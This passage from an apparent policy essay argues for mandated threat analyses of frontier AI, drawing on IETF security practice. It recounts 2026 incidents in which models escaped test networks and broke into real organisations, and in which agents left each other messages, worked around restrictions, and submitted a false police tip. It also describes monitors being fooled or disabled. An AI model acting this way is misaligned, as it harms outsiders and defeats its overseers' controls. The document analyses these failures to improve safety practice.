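The EU Code is the closest to the IETF rule. It specifies most of what the analysis must contain, makes it compulsory for companies that use the Code to comply, and gives an outside body the power to act if the analysis is bad. It goes further than RFC 3552 by requiring companies to say when a decision would no longer be justified. However, an area director reads a specification before the IETF publishes it, and any member of the public can do the same, whereas the AI Office may receive its copy of the analysis on the day of release and the public may see only a summary.

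California largely lets developers decide which threats to analyze and in how much depth, and New York will do the same. The NIST documents also let developers decide whether to write an analysis at all. None of these laws or documents requires an independent search for weaknesses in a framework before it takes effect. Whether an agent protocol gets that kind of review before adoption currently depends on whether its designers bring it to the IETF, and MCP spread without going through that process.

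## The 2026 incidents as a test of existing analyses

During tests in 2026, several AI models broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks, risk reports and test results about what their models might do wrong, so readers can check whether those documents named this kind of failure, excluded it or didn't cover it. The check depends on hindsight, because people who know how an accident happened can easily think of the question that would have prevented it.

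### Claude models in real companies' systems

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. In four cases, a configuration error left the practice network open to the internet, and the models attacked real organisations. Anthropic dates the first case to January 2026 but did not find it until August. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers the other three, the earliest of which dates to April.

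Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic had assumed that the exercises were cut off from the internet, and told the models so in their instructions. It blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the exercises. The assumption mattered because Anthropic ran the models without the usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability.

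In October 2025, three months before the first incident, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on sabotage by its models. The report covered autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe and left out lesser misbehaviour, such as rigging code to pass a test. This scope in effect excluded a break-in at one company, which is serious but hardly a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, 2026, considers a model that tampers with the systems or decisions of the organisation using it. The victims of the incidents were outsiders, whom Anthropic didn't mention in that threat model.

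The behaviour itself was more familiar. Anthropic found that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, one system card recorded a model reaching outside systems after researchers had told it to try.

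Anthropic had therefore already published the main elements, but apparently nobody had considered what they implied for its own test environments. It had never tested a model on an exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and had no permitted solution. The company wrote in July that practice networks full of fictional targets may seem low-risk, and that it had to change how it models such threats.

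A failure analysis might also have examined Anthropic's decision to remove training exercises that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting that a task was impossible. The company trained one version with the exercises and one without. It chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within normal variation. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The evidence at the time was limited, so a written analysis might not have changed the choice, but it would have recorded what the company was giving up.

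On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so isolation was not the assumption that failed in this case. They must have been relying, at least in part, on the model to stay within its task. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

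### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in an environment it described as "highly isolated". The models, working as agents, got onto the internet and searched for the answers to the test. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

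According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the environment's controls were meant to address this danger, specifically unauthorised network activity and poor visibility into what models did online. Agents could install software only through an internal service, which OpenAI assumed would keep them off the open internet. The assumption was wrong because the service had flaws nobody knew about.

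OpenAI's published policy gave little protection here. Its April 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical threshold, so the requirement apparently did not apply to the research model that did most of the damage in July 2026.

The test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in messages they left for one another. OpenAI had not expected agents in separate test runs to cooperate in this way. It now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

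OpenAI had several warnings that the isolation was failing:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent with internet access it was not supposed to have.
- On June 27, a monitoring alert led staff to a test run that was probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop the run.
- On July 5, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the internal service. They took it offline and made repairs.
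- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

The leaders in charge of incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner. By July 5 it had good evidence against its own assumption, but it seems to have lacked a rule specifying which observations would overturn the assumption and who then had to stop the tests. Without such a rule, the staff on call in June could still have let the run continue even if OpenAI had written a more thorough threat analysis.

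### Actions on real websites

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

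Anthropic had named this kind of incident more clearly in advance than any of the others. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes the company's February 11, 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which recorded that models had sent emails and taken risky actions in coding tasks without asking permission. The false tip came five months later, from a different model. Anthropic knew that its models sometimes acted without permission, and still gave them live internet access in some tests. It may have judged the risk acceptable, but the February report was about sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and a false tip is far less serious.

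### What RFC 3552's questions would have caught

The last column of this table is a judgement made in hindsight. It assumes someone would have applied RFC 3552's questions to a test environment, although Rescorla and Korver wrote them for protocols.

| Incident | Earlier document | What the document covered | Assumption that failed | Would RFC 3552's list have asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in companies' systems, from January 2026 | Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025; its risk update, April 2026 | Sabotage with catastrophic results; harm to the organisation using the model | The exercises had no internet access | Yes |
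| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Cyber ability, with safeguards in development only at the top threshold | The internal service would keep agents off the internet | Yes, but OpenAI already had an answer |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Actions without permission | A model would stop at a restriction | No |

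RFC 3552 has a rule against relying on a firewall. Anyone who applied it to Anthropic's exercises would have had to explain in writing why a model could not reach the internet, and would probably have tested the connection. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet connection among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

The item on naming the protections expected from another protocol applies to the misunderstanding with Irregular. The equivalent would have been a written requirement that Irregular block internet access. Irregular could then have confirmed or corrected that requirement.

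McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, argued that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were both failures of containment, and that the security basics of the past three decades still determine how such cases turn out. This makes it more plausible that a reviewer without special insight into AI could have raised the issue beforehand.

The list may not have been enough, for two reasons. First, RFC 3552 treats the computers at either end of a connection as trustworthy, and in these tests the danger came from software running on one of them. Someone who followed the list closely might have checked for intrusion from outside without considering whether the model could get out. Second, somebody at OpenAI had already considered unauthorised network activity and designed controls against it. A reviewer would have had to doubt those controls, which is much harder than noticing that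 a threat had been left out.

None of RFC 3552's questions would have led an analyst directly to the false tip, because the model had legitimate access to the web and misused it. STPA suits that failure better because it requires analysts to consider whether sending each command could cause harm.

### What the disclosures leave out

The incidents were few, and most of what is known about them comes from the companies whose models caused them. Hugging Face detected its intruder without OpenAI's help and announced the breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. By contrast, the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed anything.

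Companies can also overlook incidents in their own records. Anthropic found the January case while collecting transcripts for METR, the organisation it had asked to investigate the other three. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. That report could not have mentioned the January incident, which involved an early version of the same model, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on that scale. It also reports that researchers accused OpenAI's agents of using at least ten undisclosed sites.

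A company's first explanation may also be wrong. In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, and found that the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. Someone who read only the July account might have concluded that checking the network settings would be enough.

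Six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first scan led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This rate roughly indicates how rare break-ins were in one company's tests. It doesn't measure how often a threat analysis prevented one, because nobody publishes a count of the dangers that staff noticed on paper and removed before a test began.

### METR's review of the August risk report

Outside review found a different kind of problem in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One section covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just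 under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a true figure above two was plausible.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

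The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of where the threshold lies and because the public version left out how unsure Anthropic was, though it is far too small to matter as a measurement. Only a reviewer with access to the private version could have noticed the omission.

METR (2026) had already found in May that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR criticised Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey and thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

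On the same day as its review of the August report, METR released a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other developers. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the redacted evidence supports the estimate. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

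Anthropic had already told investors that it might imminently meet its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed the decision to what it expected from future models and to its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. The policy allows either basis, so the company accepted METR's practical conclusion without conceding that the August report was wrong.

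METR's access varies a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewed section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the numbered claim "Threat modeling is sufficient". Reviewers who see only the report can test the argument for that claim, but they can't search the transcripts for failures the company missed.

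Outside reviewers can make optimistic assumptions too. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and had disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for current models, because monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In the Mythos 5 incident, however, the model's written reasoning made monitoring less effective. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. The cases differ, since Mythos 5 was not trying to deceive a monitor, but they suggest that reading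 a model's reasoning is a less reliable safeguard than METR's result implied.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI shut down the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it paused some reinforcement learning for about two weeks. According to OpenAI, another research model gained limited internet access in September despite these measures, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

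After that, OpenAI stopped relying on restricted access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported on October 23 that the company will no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also now requires reviews between stages and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

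The automatic stop is probably the most useful of these changes, because it allows for another isolation failure. In June, the decision to stop was left to whoever was on call.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it first found signs of internet access. It has since added monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, set security requirements for outside partners, and built a test modelled on the incidents, with a misconfigured exercise and no permitted solution. In that test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside the test, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

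In October Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent another false police tip during a test, but it makes the tests less realistic. Customers will use the released models on the open web, so Anthropic still needs a way to find out what a model does when a real website refuses a request.

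## Arguments for and against a mandate, and how one could be designed

The case for a mandate depends on several separate claims:

1. Writing down how a design could fail makes its authors consider problems they would otherwise miss.
2. Other people can check an assumption once it is in writing.
3. A list of excluded threats lets others dispute the exclusions.
4. People who depend on the design learn what risk remains.
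5. Too few developers will do this well unless somebody requires it.

If all five claims are true and the benefits outweigh the costs, somebody should require a threat analysis before adoption. The evidence is better for some than for others.

### Testing the premises

Rescorla and Korver give a security section two purposes: to make authors consider security and to inform readers. They also call earlier sections "relatively weak", so requiring the heading did not reliably make authors consider security. Specific questions seem to work better, as they did when Housley put them to DKIM's supporters and when students used STRIDE, although the students still missed many threats. Writing does prompt thought, but mostly about what the questions cover.

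The claim that threat analysis helps people check assumptions has the most support. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) argues that threat modelling sets out the assumptions behind a claim about risk, so that people can challenge them as threats change. For example, an engineer who reads that a practice network has no internet connection can try to connect. But someone has to be assigned to do this, so a mandate should specify who checks each assumption and when.

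Exclusions are also easier to dispute when they are written down, as Anthropic's published reasons for leaving some insiders out of scope showed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares the policies of twelve developers as they stood in April 2026. Four of the developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) described no attacker for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, so outsiders can't tell whom those companies had ruled out. But a list of exclusions contains only threats that its writers thought of. OAuth's designers probably never considered the dishonest server behind the mix-up attack, so they wouldn't have listed it.

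Telling readers about the residual risk helps only those who can act on it. Peter Gutmann's *The Anatomy of a Dysfunctional Standards Body*, slides attacking the IETF, gives an example from SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. The security section of one draft warns in capitals that the encryption it specifies has a known vulnerability, and tells people to add a countermeasure before using it. Gutmann cites a study which found that almost nobody gets the countermeasure right. With AI, many of the people at risk are not users. A patient can do little about a model that might help someone attack the hospital's computers, but a regulator or a company's board can act on that information.

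The last premise is about incentives. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that a company pays the full cost of preparing for failure while the benefits spread across society, and that managers resist written triggers because these limit their discretion. However, Anthropic's policy already requires more on residual risk than RFC 3552 does. A mandate would therefore change the least at companies that already do the most, and some of the others might respond with filler.

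### The analogy with protocols

A protocol is a fixed text that programmers at many unrelated organisations implement. A frontier model is produced by training and usually run by one company, and each new version may behave differently.

That last difference weakens part of the case for acting early. Nobody can recall a flawed protocol from thousands of products, whereas a company that hosts its own model can change a filter or switch the model off the same day. But the company can't do this once it has published the weights. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo harm that happens during training or testing.

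A more serious problem is that RFC 3552 assumes computers are uncompromised, while an AI model may act against its developer's intent on the developer's own machines. Even with the change that Arkko and Farrell proposed, protocol designers would still trust the computer they were protecting. An AI developer also has to plan for misbehavior by a program running on its own computers.

Some of the protocol designers' methods could help with this. Arkko and Farrell note that many protocols are built so that someone who breaks into a computer today can't read messages sent earlier, and that Certificate Transparency is meant to stop certificate authorities from issuing valid certificates in secret. Rough equivalents for a model would be passwords that expire after each task and logs that the model can't alter. They also suggest starting a design from the participants in a system, their roles, and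 how far each should be able to control the others. An AI developer could apply this advice almost unchanged by listing the model as one of the participants.

The claims about assumptions and exclusions therefore carry over well to everything around the model, such as networks, permissions, staff procedures and the wording of thresholds, because people design those things and can say exactly how they should work. These claims carry over less well to the model's own behavior. An analyst can write "the model will stop at a restriction", but tests can check this only in a sample of situations, so the analysis should also cover what happens if the assumption is false. The claims about prompting thought, informing readers and incentives don't depend on the analogy.

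### Boilerplate and false assurance

Some IETF authors meet the rule with a sentence pointing to an earlier document, and a company with a legal department could easily comply in the same way with a longer text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI developers, warns that audits could likewise become "a checkbox exercise". It recommends a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

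The form can also discourage filler. If every defence must come with a test and its result, even a non-expert reviewer can spot a missing result. The form should accept "we found nothing", with a description of the search, because students who had to fill every box in STRIDE's table invented threats.

False assurance is harder to prevent, because a long and careful analysis can persuade a board that a model is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor quoted in the threat actor taxonomy, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A list of threats has the same weakness. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), required "a compelling case" that the company had "sufficiently mapped out" the ways people could misuse a model, but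 nobody can really show that such a map is complete.

It would be more honest for a mandate to require a record of who searched for threats, how, and for how long. Ee and colleagues suggest having several independent teams identify risks and having someone challenge the original analysis. They cite the Fukushima nuclear plant, where one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. Two teams at the same company could likewise miss a threat for the same reason, so it makes sense for at least one to come from outside.

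### A guide for attackers

Protocol designers can usually publish an attack together with a defence, but that may be impossible for a biological weapon. The usual proposal is to publish part of the analysis and show the rest to reviewers. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted version.

This answers most of the objection, but it gives companies a chance to hide embarrassing findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sensible check, under which the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information and the reviewer would state publicly whether the redactions matter to the conclusions. A rule like this would have helped with Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version left out how close the company's estimate was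 to its threshold.

### No agreed attacker

Critics can also object that nobody agrees on which attackers an AI company should plan for. The twelve policies use labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", often without defining them. One exception is the developer Magic, which describes the attacker in one scenario as a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

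The result of a test can depend on which attacker the company assumes. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 3 percent of independent attempts. An attacker who can make five attempts has about a 14 percent chance of at least one success, while one who can make 100 has about a 95 percent chance. If the company doesn't state how many attempts it assumes, readers can't tell which figure applies.

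A mandate can require companies to describe an attacker without requiring them all to choose the same one. The taxonomy offers six headings for this description: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. It also recommends that developers fix these assumptions before running their evaluations, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. That would make it harder to choose a weaker attacker after seeing a worrying result.

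Specifying the attacker can also save time. Gutmann describes a debate on an IETF mailing list that ran into a fourth week. It concerned an attacker who already has a private key and uses a timing attack to learn its length, which is public anyway. A reviewer from the security directorate asked whether the concern would be addressed. An agreed description of the attacker might have ended the discussion on the first day.

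### Delay and the supply of reviewers

A short analysis can be done quickly, as DKIM's supporters found, but approval can take much longer. Requiring approval can therefore delay safety improvements as well as dangerous products. In 2016 Gutmann posted recommendations for using TLS 1.2 in industrial equipment that stays in service for decades. By his account, IETF officials asked him to wait for TLS 1.3, then sent him to a different publication route, where one of them rejected the document. After nine years it was still unpublished. He also had to threaten a vote of no confidence before the working group's chairs would accept a simple fix for a known flaw in TLS.

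Reviewers should have a deadline. If they miss it, easily reversible work could go ahead, but publishing a model's weights would still need approval. Urgent security fixes could go out first and be analyzed afterwards.

The shortage of reviewers is probably the strongest practical objection to a mandate. It already affects the IETF's triage team for TLS, and AI has similar difficulties. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Demand for reviewers will also grow because a new Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit.

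Ee and colleagues expected common standards to save companies from duplicating each other's threat modelling. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations pool their expertise in consortia. Reviewers could also concentrate on what has changed since the last analysis. These measures would help, but they won't quickly produce many people who understand both biological weapons and language models. This shortage is a good reason to start with a few developers and their riskiest decisions, because rushed reviews could add to false assurance.

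### Capture by large firms

If a mandate relies on a standards body, the largest companies may end up writing the rules. Gutmann calls the IETF's meetings "pay-to-play" and estimates that sending one employee costs about 10,000 Australian dollars. He also cites a figure that 35 percent of RFC authors came from ten companies. His strongest example is a 2008 draft that, he says, made it easier to exploit a backdoor placed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). An NSA employee and the working group's chair wrote the draft. It disclosed its government funding, and hardly anyone objected.

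Gutmann writes as an aggrieved participant, and his slides are partly satire, but his worry applies strongly to AI, where a few companies employ many of the leading specialists. He proposes moving all decisions to open mailing lists, giving each active organisation one vote, and reviewing unused standards to find out what went wrong. Mengesha suggests a technical panel with rotating members. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between a company and its auditor, and rules against companies shopping around for a lenient auditor. None of these measures would remove the large firms' advantage in expertise.

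Small companies would find the paperwork harder to afford than large ones would. Limiting the mandate to frontier developers, as California does, largely avoids this problem.

### Putting immature practice into law

Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure many of AI's dangers, so a law that prescribed today's methods could force companies to keep using bad ones. Ee and colleagues warn that rigid evaluation methods may quickly become obsolete, and recommend that guidelines specify the outcomes to test for.

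A mandate can fix the questions and leave the methods open. A law could require companies to state which attackers they have excluded and why, and let a technical body update the guidance on how to answer. The IETF planned for some flexibility of this kind. When Bellovin published model wording for working groups' charters, he noted that it might vary over time and between groups. But the IETF has never replaced its 2003 guide, so even flexible rules can become outdated. Giving the guidance an expiry date would force someone to review it.

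### Who holds what

None of the following positions should be read as supporting or opposing the full proposal. Ee and colleagues, writing for IAPS, asked NIST for guidance on threat modelling, not a requirement. IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* also recommends that developers and policymakers start with a checklist of essential safety activities and build detailed databases of attackers' techniques for later use.

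In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wants to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute isn't a regulator, so this statement describes its own role and leaves open whether Parliament should impose a mandate.

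Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a firmer view the following month. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of safety evidence before release and of independent checks on companies' claims. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models. It thought a legal duty on developers to prevent harm might be needed, along with more flexible regulation.

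Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. This is a different obligation from writing a threat analysis, although testers would need some list of threats to decide what to test. Microsoft also wants companies to have a protected way to share near misses, which could eventually provide the record of prevented accidents that nobody keeps now.

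Others prefer self-regulation. In October the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves questions unanswered. Gutmann's complaints concern how the IETF makes decisions, and he proposes no rule for AI, but they are a reason for caution about letting a similar body decide whether a safety framework has met a threat analysis requirement.

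### Design choices

The team that builds a system should normally write the analysis, because it knows the details and can change the design. An outsider should make a separate list of threats before reading the team's version. Otherwise the outsider will probably correct the threats the team listed and overlook the ones it missed.

Reviewers need access that fits the claims they are checking. A reviewer with only ordinary customer access to a model can't find out whether a test network is sealed. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the same access as employees who do similar work, with a stated reason for every refusal. They want this to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and think the top two aren't yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level, roughly the best of current practice,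 as a baseline for frontier developers, and the next level for the most advanced ones.

The requirement should be strictest where mistakes are hardest to undo, so a body should need approval before it publishes a standard, and a company before it releases a model's weights. For a new version of its framework, a company may only need to file the analysis and give reviewers a fixed period to object. Training and dangerous tests fall between the two. A company could approve most of them internally, provided that a reviewer can take a serious objection to the board and, if the board ignores it, to a government body. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar route for unresolved concerns.

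The public version can usually include the general types of attacker, the exclusions and the reasons for them, the main assumptions and the residual risk. Detailed attack steps and network settings should stay confidential. Mengesha makes a similar division in a proposed registry of emergency plans, where a public authority would keep a widely available library of scenarios and companies would file their responses under restricted access.

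A revision trigger needs an observation, an action and a person responsible. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, which is much safer than waiting for somebody to reopen the question. Mengesha goes further and suggests that companies post a bond they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. A trigger set too low will go off constantly and lose credibility, while one set too high lets harm build up. Triggers are of little use for copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the developer has to consider the possible triggering events before release.

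### A worked example

The following one-page analysis is an illustration with an invented developer, model and supplier. The developer is about to test Model A's hacking ability on a practice network, with the model's usual safeguards switched off.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 5,000 runs over two weeks, on a network built by an outside supplier |
| Attackers | Ten professional hackers with several months and €1 million, who want the weights or the attack programs that Model A writes; an employee who uses the unguarded model for private hacking |
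| Failures without an attacker | Model A leaves the network and attacks a real organisation; separate runs leave each other messages and cooperate |
| Assumption 1 | No machine on the network can reach the internet. The supplier confirms this in writing, and our engineers try to connect from every machine before the first run and every morning |
| Assumption 2 | The server that supplies software to the model can't be used as a way out. Our security team attacks it for three days before testing starts |
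| Assumption 3 | The monitor will notice an escape even if Model A believes the target is simulated. We stage 50 escapes to check |
| Exclusions and reasons | Spies who break into the building, because the company's general security plan covers them; misuse by customers, because none will have access and we will analyse release separately |
| Defences | A block on outside traffic that Model A can't change; passwords that expire after each run; two employees present whenever anyone uses the unguarded model; a permitted way to report that a task is impossible |
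| Residual risk | An unknown flaw in the software server could let Model A out for a short time before the automatic stop. The head of security accepts this risk for two weeks only |
| Revision triggers | All runs stop automatically if any machine reaches the internet. They also stop if Model A or the server changes, the monitor misses a staged escape, or another developer reports a similar incident. Only the head of security can restart them, after a new review |

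Most of the work is in the checks. Writing the page might take a day, but three days of attacks on the software server require skilled people, and a failed check could delay the test. The document gives a reviewer specific evidence to ask for, such as the supplier's letter and the results of the 50 staged escapes. It also means that an engineer who finds an open connection at night doesn't have to decide whether it is serious enough to stop the test.

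A reviewer would also have reason to ask for a number in the residual risk entry. If break-ins were as common as in Anthropic's scan of its own tests, about one in 23,500 runs, 5,000 runs would produce 0.2 break-ins on average. That is uncomfortably high for an attack on a real organisation. Anthropic's rate may not apply here, because its break-ins came from networks left open by mistake, which the checks on the first assumption are meant to prevent. The developer should explain this in the analysis and let the reviewer judge whether the checks are good enough.

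The entry about runs cooperating is there because OpenAI's agents did this in 2026. An analyst writing a year earlier might well have left it out.
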